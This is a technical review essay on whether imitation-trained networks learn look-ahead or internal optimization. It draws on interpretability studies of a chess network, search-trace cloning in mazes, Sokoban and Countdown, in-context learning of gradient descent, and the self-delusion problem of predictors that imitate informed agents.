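Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information stored in a particular place. Jenner and colleagues made an altered copy of each position by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose changes that made T82 rate the winning move much lower but barely affected the tiny network's output. They ran T82 on both positions, then ran it on the original again with one square's activations in one layer replaced by those from the altered position. If T82 then gives the winning move a lower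 probability, that square held information it was using.

They measured confidence in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the winning move. Patching the square where the follow-up lands (h4 in the example) had its effect in the middle of the network. In layer 10, it lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, patching the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% to 37%.

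Jenner and colleagues also looked for how this information reaches the decision. An attention head in T82 carries information between squares, with one weight for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares. The whole network has about 1.5 million such weights. In head 12 of layer 12, they set a single weight to zero, cutting the link from the follow-up's landing square to the first move's landing square. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

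Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece. The researchers counted 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the example, they could stop the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except to d4, where the rook starts. The network could then still register the rook's move to h4, but not what the rook would attack from there. In puzzles whose best line continues after the follow-up, this kind of intervention lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

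Finally, they trained a probe to read the follow-up from the activations. The probe takes the landing square $t$ of the first move and gives every square $y$ a probability of being where the follow-up lands:

$$P(y \mid t) = \frac{\exp(h_y^\top M h_t)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(h_{y'}^\top M h_t)}$$

Here $h_y$ is the list of activations on square $y$, and $M$ is a matrix that the probe learns. After layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of T82 with random parameters, so the probe wasn't computing the answer by itself. The 92% figure is for hard puzzles that T82 solves and that have a nearly forced line. Accuracy would probably be lower in ordinary positions, where the best continuation is often unclear.

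h4 could matter because of a pattern in the current position. A rule such as "sacrifice the knight if a rook can reach h4 and the enemy king is trapped" also needs information from h4, but the network could apply it without working through a sequence of moves. The probe and the rook heads make a rule this simple unlikely, because they show the network using what the rook would do after it arrived. The network could still be using a large collection of more detailed rules. Patching the opponent's reply square, where it was a separate square, also had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may have been too obvious in these puzzles to matter.

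### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer lines in T82. He counts each side's turn as one move, so his "seventh move" is the player's own fourth. A probe predicted that move's landing square with low accuracy, but better than a probe on a random network did. The player's third move was easier to predict, and patching its landing square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle.

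The results depended heavily on the type of position. Cruz grouped the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The layer-12 head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves to a different square, as in the knight example. When all the captures happen on one square, two heads in layer 11 mattered more. When the first move, the reply and the follow-up all land on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. The layer-12 head also had a larger effect in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer had a larger effect in lines that don't.

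A chess engine's search uses the same procedure for captures, checkmates and quiet moves, so this dependence looks more like a set of specialized tricks than a general search. However, the tricks are reusable. The layer-12 head responded to the same pattern of captures whether it began with the player's first move or later in the line. A network that had only memorized how particular combinations begin would not be expected to treat their later stages the same way.

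Cruz also tested whether T82 considers more than one line, which Jenner and colleagues had not done. He used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where the network gave each move a probability of about half. When he patched the landing square of the follow-up move in one line, the first move of the other line often became more likely. T82 therefore processes later moves from both lines in the same pass.

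This is the best evidence that T82 compares options, but it is weaker than it sounds because the output probabilities have to add up to 1, so lowering one move's score makes the other moves more likely. If two moves have a probability of 50% each and the score of one falls by 1, its probability drops to 27% and the other's rises to 73%, though the other's score hasn't changed. The network may score each line separately and compare them only at the output. That would still be a small search if the scores reflected where each line leads, but they could instead reflect how closely each line resembles combinations that worked in the training data. Cruz concludes that he can't tell from his results whether T82 is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

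### Solutions that the output drops

Look-ahead could be present without determining the move. To see how T82's choice of move develops, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used the logit lens. After each layer, they switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed the current activations to the part of the network that outputs moves, which gave a complete policy at each depth. Counting layers from 0, the policy after layer 10 played at a rating of 1,082, the one after layer 12 at 1,356, and the full network at 2,268.

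Filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues yielded 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move was the top choice in a middle layer but not in the output, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The filters required T82 to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so it could evidently play the rest of the line.

In one of these puzzles, Black can force checkmate in two moves, starting with a queen capture on f1 that gives check. The table shows the probability of that move and of the two moves ranked above it in the output.

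| Read after | Queen takes on f1 | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Output | 5.8% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

After layer 12, the network gives the right move, a capture, a probability of 88%. Two layers later it ranks retreating the queen to c8 higher, although Stockfish rates Black almost five pawns worse off after that retreat. The capture already had a probability of 46% after the first layer, which is too early for much look-ahead, and early layers tend to favor captures in general. But the rise from 60% to 88% comes in layer 12, which contains the head that carries information back from the follow-up. Cutting that head's single link reduced the capture's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead therefore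 seems to have supported the capture until the end, even though other parts of the network outweighed it.

The same tests gave similar results across the other dropped solutions. Patching the landing squares of later moves had an unusually large effect, and a probe could read the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. It is harder to say how often a middle layer found the solution because of look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had indicated look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the single link in layer 12 displaced that move in 29.9% of them, while cutting all the head's other links displaced it in 9.8%. Cutting both the layer 12 link and one in layer 13 displaced it in 44.4%. These are lower limits, since the information may travel by other routes, but some of the middle-layer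 solutions may also have come from a simple heuristic that favors captures and checks.

### A preference for safe play

Of the 8,648 puzzles whose solutions the network dropped, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers are biased toward safe moves, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

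They measured this preference with quantities from an older version of Stockfish, such as the safety of the player's king and the strength of the opponent's threats. For a quantity $c$, the preference of layer $\ell$ is the average change in $c$ that its policy would bring about:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the current position, $s_m$ is the position after move $m$, and $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that the layer assigns to the move. Suppose one move adds 20 points of king safety and another subtracts 40. A layer that assigns them probabilities of 75% and 25% has a preference of $0.75 \times 20 - 0.25 \times 40 = 5$. A later layer that assigns them 95% and 5% has a preference of 17. In T82, the late layers shifted toward safer play on measures of this kind.

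To test whether the preference causes the errors, the researchers changed it directly. They calculated the direction in activation space that makes T82 give more weight to the opponent's threats, and shifted the activations in layer 13 the opposite way. T82 then solved 71.7% of the puzzles whose solutions it had dropped. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Shifting the activations in random directions helped much less.

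This supports the explanation, but the 71.7% does not measure how often a preference for safety was the sole cause. Puzzle solutions often involve sacrifices, so weakening that preference should help a network solve puzzles whether or not it had already found the answer. In the general set, the same change solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, and it recovered 62.4% of the dropped solutions. The difference suggests that having the answer in a middle layer made it easier to recover.

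The errors did not come from the teacher. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in Leela's training on these positions, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. The student probably never saw positions like these in training, so its general preference for safety went uncorrected there. The internal evidence suggests that T82 could often look ahead in these puzzles, although its final moves alone might not show it.

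### How close this comes to an optimizer

T82 looks ahead in the sense that information about future moves influences its current choice, at least in some difficult positions. There is much weaker evidence that it also searches for moves that serve an internal objective, as an optimizer would.

The network has a second output, trained on the results of games, which estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The two outputs often disagree about which move is best, though they should agree if this estimate were the objective and the network chose moves by maximizing it. In 97.0% of the puzzles with dropped solutions, the result output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move T82 chose. In the queen puzzle, it gave Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture on f1 and 0.3% after the retreat to c8.

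Those two estimates come from separate runs of the network, each on a position that had already arisen. On the original position, the result output gave Black only a 1.4% chance of winning, which is consistent with the network's choice of a losing move. So the network can recognize a won position when given it as input, but it doesn't reliably take that evaluation into account one move earlier. A one-move search added around the network would do this.

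Intervening on the objective would be more informative, but none of these experiments attempted it. If researchers found an internal representation of winning and reversed it, a network that optimizes for winning should start choosing moves that lose, and its look-ahead should follow lines that end in its own defeat. Steering against safety changed which moves T82 preferred, but a preference for safe moves can be a habit rather than a goal that guides a search.

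### Cloning or game results

The second output, which predicts the game's result, also makes it uncertain whether cloning produced the look-ahead. T82's loss, like AlphaGo Zero's, adds a penalty for wrong predictions of the result to the cloning loss. (A third output predicts how long the game will last.) The outputs share 15 layers, which contain most of the parameters, so training adjusts those layers to reduce both parts of the loss at once.

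Either part of the training could reward look-ahead. In the knight puzzle, noticing the rook's checkmate helps a network predict both that the search will favor the knight move and that White will win. All the mechanisms that Jenner and colleagues found are in the shared layers. The link in layer 12 probably serves move prediction, because it carries information to the first move's landing square, where the move output reads that move's score. But training on game results may have created the information that the link carries.

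Nobody seems to have run these tests on a chess network trained only to copy a teacher's moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the network of Ruoss and colleagues, which has a similar design and strength, may have learned to look ahead, but they didn't examine it. That network also learned from Stockfish's estimates of the winning chances, so it isn't a pure clone either. Mészáros and colleagues studied a pure clone of Stockfish but examined only its moves. Jiao and colleagues looked inside Maia-2, which predicts human moves, for concepts that describe the current board.

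The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could train two networks of T82's design on the same search results, omit the outputs for game result and game length from one, and apply patching and link removal to both. If the effects were about as large in the network without those outputs, cloning would be enough to produce look-ahead.

### Planning without a search to copy

Finding look-ahead in the student wouldn't show that it had copied the teacher's search procedure, because look-ahead can also arise in networks trained without a searching teacher. Some of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them back, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

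Sandmann and colleagues cite two studies that found planning inside networks that play this game: *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026). They report that the planning mechanism affects what the network does in both cases. The "model-free" agent in the first study learned from reward, without a built-in model of the game to plan with. It had no search results to imitate, so the need to choose well in a game where moves have lasting consequences was apparently enough to produce planning.

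The Sokoban results are only loosely comparable to chess, because Taufeeque and colleagues studied a recurrent network, which runs the same layers repeatedly and can therefore carry out more steps in sequence than T82 can in a single pass. The results still strengthen the doubt about T82's training, since a reward for solving puzzles is closer to a game result than to a teacher's move. They show that learning from outcomes can produce planning by itself, but whether learning from a teacher's moves can also do so by itself remains untested in chess.

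## Copying the steps of a search, a learner or gradient descent

A chess student trained only on moves gets no example of how to search, so it has to develop any look-ahead by itself. Researchers have also trained students on the steps a teacher takes to reach its answers. These teachers have included search programs, agents that were still learning their tasks, and gradient descent.

### Mazes and a repeated rule

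Yang and colleagues tried procedure cloning in mazes, with a teacher that used breadth-first search. This search spreads outward from the walker's square, one step at a time in every open direction, until it reaches the goal, and then traces the route back. The teacher's steps were recorded as maps of the search's progress, and the student network learned to predict each map from the one before. To choose a move, the researchers ran the network repeatedly on its own output until the traced route reached the walker's square.

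The student had a 100% success rate on maze layouts it hadn't seen. In 32-by-32 mazes, an ordinary clone trained only on the moves nearly always reached the goal in its training mazes but never in a new layout. A third student trained on the same maps but predicted them as a separate output instead of using them to work out its move. That helped in 16-by-16 mazes but not in the larger ones. The maps therefore seem to have helped mainly because the first student used them to work out its move.

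*Thought Cloning* (2023) reports a similar result in BabyAI, a simulated world of simple tasks, where the teacher's actions were paired with artificially generated "thoughts". Students that copied both the thoughts and the actions did better than students that copied only the actions, even when the latter had extra room for hidden computation.

The maze student mostly had to learn a simple rule, to mark every open square next to a marked one. The rule doesn't compare routes, but repeating it finds a shortest route because it reaches nearer squares first. The researchers wrote the loop that repeats the rule, so the network and the loop together come much closer to meeting Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer than the network does alone.

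Some recordings of a "procedure" leave out most of the search. Yang and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search as the teacher for MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, but saved only the search's final plan. The student predicts an image of the state in which the plan ends, then predicts the moves in reverse order, back to the current one. It scored higher than ordinary clones, and higher than the search itself when the researchers added random disturbances to the games. The student predicts only one plan, so its success doesn't show that it compares options.

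### A search written as text

In the maze experiment, the researchers chose the format of each step and supplied the loop. A language model doesn't need that loop, because it reads its own output as it writes. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) used this in *Beyond A\** to train transformers to write out a search by A*, a standard planning algorithm. A* keeps a list of positions to explore. For each position $n$, it adds the cost of getting there, $c(n)$, to an estimate of the remaining cost, $h(n)$, and explores the position with the lowest total first. The recording of a search has an entry for each time A* adds a position to the list or finishes with it, along with both numbers, and ends with the plan.

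In mazes, the students reproduced A*'s search and plan exactly in more than 90% of test cases, often writing thousands of tokens without an error. Students trained on the plans alone wrote about a tenth as much but did worse, unless they had a lot of training data. They also got worse much faster as the mazes grew. The test mazes were new but came from the same generator as the training mazes, so these results don't show that a student can apply the search to larger mazes than it trained on.

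Lehnert and colleagues also trained students on Sokoban and tested them on 200 new puzzles.

| Student's training | Parameters | Solved | Solved with an optimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Search and plan | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Search and plan, then three rounds of further training | 45 million | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| Plans only | 175 million | 95.7% | 90.0% |
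| Search and plan | 175 million | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| Plans only | 757 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |

Copying the search raised the smallest student's share of optimal plans by four percentage points. But a 757-million-parameter student that had seen only plans found optimal plans more often than the smallest student that copied the search. At 175 million parameters, seeing the search helped a student solve puzzles more efficiently but no longer helped it solve more of them. A big enough network can evidently learn much of what the search does for puzzles like these, as the chess students did.

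The third row is Lehnert and colleagues' Searchformer. Its extra gains came from selecting for short, successful searches, a goal that the recordings of A* don't contain, rather than from cloning A*. The researchers had the search-copying student write 32 searches for each training puzzle. If the shortest search that led to an optimal plan was also shorter than the original recording, it replaced that recording. They then trained the student on the new collection and repeated the process twice. Before this training, the student's searches were about as long as A*'s. Afterward, they were on average 26.8% shorter than A*'s.

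### Mistakes in the recordings

A student can also learn from clumsier searches than A*. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. To make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, the player can compute 74 − 44 = 30 and 36 − 24 = 12, and then 30 − 12 = 18. In the recorded search, the solver tries other combinations before finding this solution, such as 44 − 36 = 8, and backtracks when they don't lead to 18.

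Twelve simple solver programs were recorded on 500,000 problems, and only 57% of the recordings reach the target. A 250-million-parameter model trained on these recordings solved 51.27% of new problems. A model of the same design solved only 25.73%, although it was trained on a correct solution to every problem. The first model still did slightly worse than the solvers did on average, but a program carried out each step for the solvers, while the model had to do the arithmetic itself and made about two errors per search.

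The recordings show which numbers the solver combined, but not the score it used to decide what to try next. The student had to make that choice without writing down a reason, so part of the procedure took place inside the network. The student doesn't seem to have copied any one solver closely, since the overlap between the positions it visited and those a solver visited was at most 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1.

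Countdown also tests whether the student searches for a stated target. The researchers left 10% of the possible targets out of training, and the search-trained student outperformed the other student by a similar margin on those. It could try combinations to reach a number that had never been a target in training, and stop when one matched. The network and its written output together therefore behave as an optimizer whose objective comes from the prompt. Here too, the written search must contribute to the answer, because the student finds its solution while writing the search.

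As with Searchformer, the most striking results came after further training. Gandhi and colleagues raised accuracy by about five percentage points by repeatedly training the student on its own successful searches, and by about six when they instead used reinforcement learning with a reward for short, correct searches. The improved models solved about 36% of a set of problems that had gone unsolved in the training recordings, but each recording came from only one of the 12 solvers, and another might have succeeded. The models also solved about 4% of the problems that none of the 12 could solve, which is a better measure of how far they surpassed their teachers.

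*Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) describes another way to go beyond the original recordings. The method inserts steps of the best solution into the student's own failed searches and trains the student on the result. The training data then includes examples of how to recover from the student's own mistakes, which the original teacher could not have provided.

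### Copying an agent while it learns

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate agents that were still learning. They ran a reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many tasks and recorded each agent's observations, actions and rewards throughout training. The student learned by ordinary behavioral cloning, but its input included a long history of these earlier observations, actions and rewards. Because the agents improve over time, the student can predict their later actions well only if it infers from the history what they have learned.

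In one task, called Dark Room, the agent has to find an invisible goal on a 9-by-9 grid. It observes its own position and gets a reward when it reaches the goal. Each attempt lasts 20 steps, starting from the center. In a harder task, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which gives $81^2 = 6{,}561$ possible combinations of key and door positions. The training data covered fewer than 2,000 of them.

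On new tasks, the student explored at first, found the reward and did better on later attempts, although its parameters never changed. It reached nearly the best possible score on key-and-door combinations that were mostly new to it. A second student, trained only on recordings of agents that had finished learning, failed to explore in most of the tasks. Those agents had already learned where the goal was, so their recordings contained no examples of looking for it.

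Laskin and colleagues also started both students in Dark Room with a history of mediocre play. The student of experts stayed at about that level, while the student of learners improved until it was nearly optimal. This ability to improve began to appear when the context was long enough to cover about one attempt, and the student needed a context of two to four attempts to learn a nearly optimal method.

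The student even learned from fewer attempts than its teacher, partly because the researchers could speed up the recordings. In one test, they kept only every tenth attempt, so the recorded agent seemed to improve much faster than the real one had. The student then improved in fewer attempts than the original agent, which suggests that it didn't copy the small parameter updates by which the agent had learned. In Dark Room, the much simpler method of wandering until a reward appears and then returning to that square would produce the same behavior.

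Simple methods like this may explain much of the improvement, but they can still be goal-directed. If someone moves the reward to a new square, the student can find it and go back there, much as the planner in the corridor followed the moved coin. In another test, the student had to choose among ten options. During training the odd-numbered options were nearly always better, but during the test the even-numbered ones were. The student still learned which options were better, almost as well as the algorithm it had copied.

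### Learning that has no fixed end

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes claims that a pure imitator lacks the open-ended learning of the human it copies. A person who starts a new job can spend years acquiring skills and ideas that nobody had at the start. A cloned student can copy what people could do when they were recorded, but its parameters stop changing when training ends.

Laskin and colleagues' experiment is a counterexample to the broadest form of this claim, because their student kept learning after training. But it had very little to learn in each new task. In Dark Room, it only needed to learn which square held the reward. It had trained on many tasks of this kind, so it could identify the new one from among the possibilities it already knew, much as a student trained on many authors works out which of them wrote a text.

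A record of a person's year learning a new field is much harder to fit into a context. To predict what the person would do at the end of that year, the student would have to work out from the record what the person had learned. If the student's parameters are fixed, it has to reconstruct that knowledge each time it acts, within the limits of its depth and context length. Laskin and colleagues kept only the most recent part of the history in the student's context, and they say the method's main limitation is the need to model much longer histories.

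Engineers could get around these limits by letting the student keep notes, which would work to the extent that the student can write down what it has learned and use it later. They could also keep training its parameters on the results of its own actions. That might produce open-ended learning, but the learning would come from the added training, not imitation, so it wouldn't contradict Byrnes.

A better test of his claim would use a task that requires a concept missing from all the training tasks, and would run for much longer than the student's context. If the student kept improving for as long as a person does, copying recorded learning would have been enough. The change to the ten-option task comes closer to this, but the student still had the same ten options and the same kind of reward.

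### A student of steepest descent

Copying a learner's actions doesn't require copying the procedure that changed its parameters. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, trained students on the steps of such a procedure. Their teacher was steepest descent, a form of gradient descent that always moves in the direction in which a function falls fastest. The function was

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^\top A\,(x-b)$$

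where $x$ is a list of four numbers, $b$ is the point where the function is lowest, and the matrix $A$ sets its shape. The matrix had a condition number of 50, which means that the function curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. It is like a long, narrow valley, where the steepest way down mostly points toward the valley floor rather than along it to the lowest point.

The researchers recorded 20,000 descents from random starting points. Each descent had 4,096 steps of length 0.005, giving about 80 million pairs of a position and the step taken from it. They held back 10% of the descents for testing. The students were transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters that took each position as a string of digits and output the step in the same form. The researchers then ran each student for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points, adding each predicted step to the current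 position to get the next one.

They split the students' error into a systematic part, called bias, and an inconsistent part, called variance. If $x_i$ is the final point of run $i$ and $\bar{x}$ is the average of the $N$ final points, the split has the form

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|x_i - b\|_A^2 \;=\; \|\bar{x} - b\|_A^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|_A^2$$

where $\|v\|_A^2 = v^\top A v$, a squared distance that counts more in the steep directions. The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance.

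Larger students had a lower loss and followed the teacher's path for longer. Bias fell much faster with size than variance did, so variance made up a larger share of the error in larger students. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the students learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. They also argue that, in general, it takes considerable effort to make a model act as an optimizer.

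One of their reasons is that only a tiny fraction of the ways a system could change over time optimize a fixed function. That is true, but systems that add numbers correctly are just as rare, and small networks can learn to add. Training doesn't pick systems at random, so a system's rarity is weak evidence of how hard it is to find. A student could also be a useful optimizer without being a perfect one, and imperfect optimizers are far more common.

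The variance in this experiment comes from differences between starting points, not from randomness. The students always wrote the most probable token, so the same starting point always led to the same final point. Suppose the function has a single input and its minimum is at 3. A student that always stops 0.1 short ends at 2.9 when it comes from the left and at 3.1 when it comes from the right. With equal numbers of runs from each side, its average is exactly 3, so all of its error counts as variance. If another student always ends at 3.1, all of its error counts as bias, though it is no more predictable than the first.

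### Moving the minimum

There is a more basic problem with saying that the students learned an objective. The function was the same in every recording, so the teacher's step depended only on its position:

$$u(x) = -0.005\,\frac{A(x-b)}{\|A(x-b)\|}$$

A student trained to copy gradient descent on a single function could learn which step to take from each point. Those steps would lead it to the minimum without any part of the student representing the function or comparing possible steps by how much they lower it.

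Suppose again that the minimum is at 3, and a student has learned only "head for 3". From any starting point, it does what the teacher does. Now move the minimum to 5 and start both at 4. The teacher calculates the new slope and steps right. The student steps left and stays at 3 once it gets there. In the original task, the student would have had no bias and no variance, so by the researchers' measure it would have looked like a perfect optimizer of the right objective.

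No student in the experiment could have passed this test, because its only input was the current position, which would have stayed the same if the function had changed. As in the corridor, we can't distinguish a student that optimizes from one that has memorized which way to go if training uses a single fixed objective. The experiment does show that larger students copy a long sequence of steps more accurately, and that their remaining errors are spread around the minimum rather than shifted to one side.

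A better version would vary the objective, as in the counter game, and describe each function in the student's input, for instance by giving its value at several points. If the student then found the minimum of a function it hadn't trained on, the arrows for any one function couldn't explain its success. Every Countdown problem already states its own target, so Countdown is better evidence that cloning can produce an optimizer, even though gradient descent sounds more like one.

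### Gradient steps inside a transformer

Hägele and colleagues' students wrote out each step of the descent. A transformer might also carry out gradient descent internally while it predicts something else. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) studied this possibility in networks trained to predict the next item in number sequences, many of which follow a hidden linear rule. If the rule is to double, for example, 1, 2, 4 continues with 8.

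To predict the next item, a network could estimate the rule from the items so far. Let $\Phi$ be its estimate, so that it predicts $\Phi s_t$ after item $s_t$. The error of this estimate on the earlier items is

$$L_t(\Phi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{t-1} \|s_{k+1} - \Phi s_k\|^2$$

If the network starts from an initial estimate $\Phi_0$ and takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to lower this error, its prediction becomes

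$$\Phi_0 s_t + \eta \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} (s_{k+1} - \Phi_0 s_k)\,(s_k^\top s_t)$$

Each term in the sum is the error that the initial estimate made on an earlier item, weighted by how closely that item matches the current one. An attention layer collects information from earlier tokens in the same way. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that a simplified attention layer can compute exactly this step, provided that each token also contains a copy of the one before it.

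In the doubling example, with $\Phi_0 = 0$ and a step size of 0.2, the prediction after 4 is $0.2 \times (2 \times 4 + 4 \times 8) = 8$, which is correct. But the same step size gives 54 for the sequence 1, 3, 9, where the correct answer is 27, so a network that can take only one fixed step will often predict the wrong number. Further layers can provably rescale the data first, so that a single step then comes close to the best estimate for any sequence, and closer still with more layers.

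These proofs show only that a transformer could work this way. To find out whether training produces one that does, von Oswald and colleagues examined trained networks, including some with seven attention layers. In the theory, each token must carry information about the previous one, and after training a simple probe could recover the previous token almost perfectly from the first layer's output. This result fits the theory but is only modest evidence for gradient descent in particular, because other methods of learning from context also need to combine information from neighboring tokens. From their wider analysis, the researchers conclude that the trained networks carry out a gradient-based procedure across several layers, which they call a mesa-optimizer.

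If they are right, ordinary training on prediction can produce an optimizer, at least in small networks and simple sequences. The data came from a rule with no goal, such as doubling each number. Finding an optimizer inside a student therefore isn't enough to show that it has taken on a teacher's goal.

### Fitting a prediction and pursuing an outcome

The objective inside these networks also differs in kind from winning a game or reaching a coin. An agent pursuing an outcome has to consider what its actions will lead to, but the error $L_t(\Phi)$ depends only on items already in the sequence, which the network's current output can't change. The optimization adjusts only the estimate of the rule.

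Suppose such a network forecasts a room's temperature, and someone connects its forecasts to the heater. An agent whose goal was to predict well, like the one janus described, would favor forecasts that kept the room steady. The optimizer inside the network would fit its rule to past readings and use it to predict the next one. Its forecasts would still affect the room and later readings, but the network wouldn't have compared possible forecasts by those effects.

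A cloned student could combine both kinds of optimization. If each recording of steepest descent had a different hidden minimum, a student that saw the earlier steps could estimate the minimum's location and then step toward it as the teacher would. Fitting the estimate would optimize for prediction, while the steps would bring the student to the teacher's outcome. Researchers could look for the estimate inside the network and change it from, say, 3 to 5. If the student then headed for 5 from any starting point, its behavior would depend on an internal representation of the target. They would still need to learn whether the student chose its steps by comparing where they led or just moved toward the target it had inferred.

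## Why a predictor of an agent acts differently from the agent

A student can predict its teacher perfectly on the recorded data and still do worse than the teacher when it acts. This can happen for two reasons that neither more recordings nor a larger network would fix. The student may treat its own actions as evidence of things that only the teacher could see, or it may choose a move as if a typical player from the data would make the moves that follow.

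### A prize behind one of two doors

In a simple game, a prize is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. The teacher can see where it is and always opens that door. The recordings include which door the teacher opened and what was behind it, but not what the teacher saw beforehand. Half of them therefore read "left, prize" and the other half "right, prize".

The best possible student gives each door a probability of 50%, and once it has read "left", it predicts a prize with certainty. Both predictions about the teacher are correct. Suppose the student now plays the game itself and randomly picks left. Its input contains "left", just as in the recordings, so it again predicts a prize with certainty, because every teacher who went left knew the prize was there. But the student chose without knowing where the prize was, so its chance of a prize is still 50%.

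*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes the same game with two boxes and calls the error a self-delusion. The error comes from confusing conditioning with intervening. Conditioning treats an action as observed, so the action is evidence about both its causes and its effects, whereas intervening treats it as set from outside, so it is evidence only about its effects. If we see people carrying umbrellas, we can infer that it is probably raining, but we learn nothing about the weather by handing out umbrellas ourselves.

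Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the student's action and $o$ what the student observes afterward. The two operations lead to different beliefs:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

Here $do(a)$ marks an action the student chose without knowing $\theta$. The second line leaves out $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that a teacher who knew $\theta$ would have taken the action. Before the door opens there is no observation $o$, so conditioning on "left" gives the left door a probability of $\frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5} = 1$, while intervening leaves it at 0.5.

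The error does little harm in this game, because opening the door reveals the truth. It lasts longer when feedback is unreliable. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five levers. One lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The teacher knows which lever is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. If the student pulls lever 3 and gets nothing, its belief that lever 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. But if it also counts its own pull as a knowledgeable teacher's pull, its belief rises to 33%, because a teacher is six times as likely to pull a lever if it is the best, and this outweighs the evidence from the failure. Each further failure on lever 3 doubles the student's odds that lever 3, rather than any given other lever, is the best.

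In two of three simulated games of twenty pulls each, a student that conditioned on its own actions settled on the wrong lever. A student that treated its actions as interventions explored more and was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of each game. These games are only an illustration, but the calculation explains why the first student tends to get stuck.

### Facts, goals and missing observations

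*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives an example from language models. A model has no information about who wrote a research paper, but it generates a sentence confidently naming Maxwell as the author. That sentence then becomes part of the model's input. People who write such sentences usually know who the author is, so the model repeats the name as a fact in the text that follows.

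The same inference can be harmless if the hidden factor is a goal. In the earlier corridor with a coin and a flag, a student that has taken two steps toward the coin becomes 99% confident that the walker wants the coin. There is no separate walker whose goal it could get wrong, so the inference only keeps its behavior consistent. The prize's location, by contrast, doesn't depend on what the student does, so the student can be wrong about it.

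The delusion also disappears if the student can see everything relevant that the teacher saw. A chess clone sees the same board as the engine, so the engine's moves don't depend on facts about the position that the clone can't see. In Dark Room, one student copied experts whose moves depended on a goal location it couldn't see. The other copied agents that were still learning, and their early moves didn't depend on hidden knowledge.

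If the teacher is still available, Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching, in which the student acts and the teacher, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what it would have done instead. The loss penalizes the student for giving the teacher's action a low probability, but the game continues from the student's own action. Recordings alone are not generally enough. If the student goes right where the recording goes left, the recording doesn't show what would have happened after going right, and another recording that starts with "right" may come from a game with a different hidden fact. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) cites later methods for cases where the hidden information stays fixed throughout an episode.

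Cloning an informed teacher can put even a student with correct beliefs at a disadvantage. If the left door had a keyhole, the student could look through it before choosing. But the teacher never needed to look, so no recording shows it looking, and a faithful clone won't look either.

### A first move for someone else to follow up

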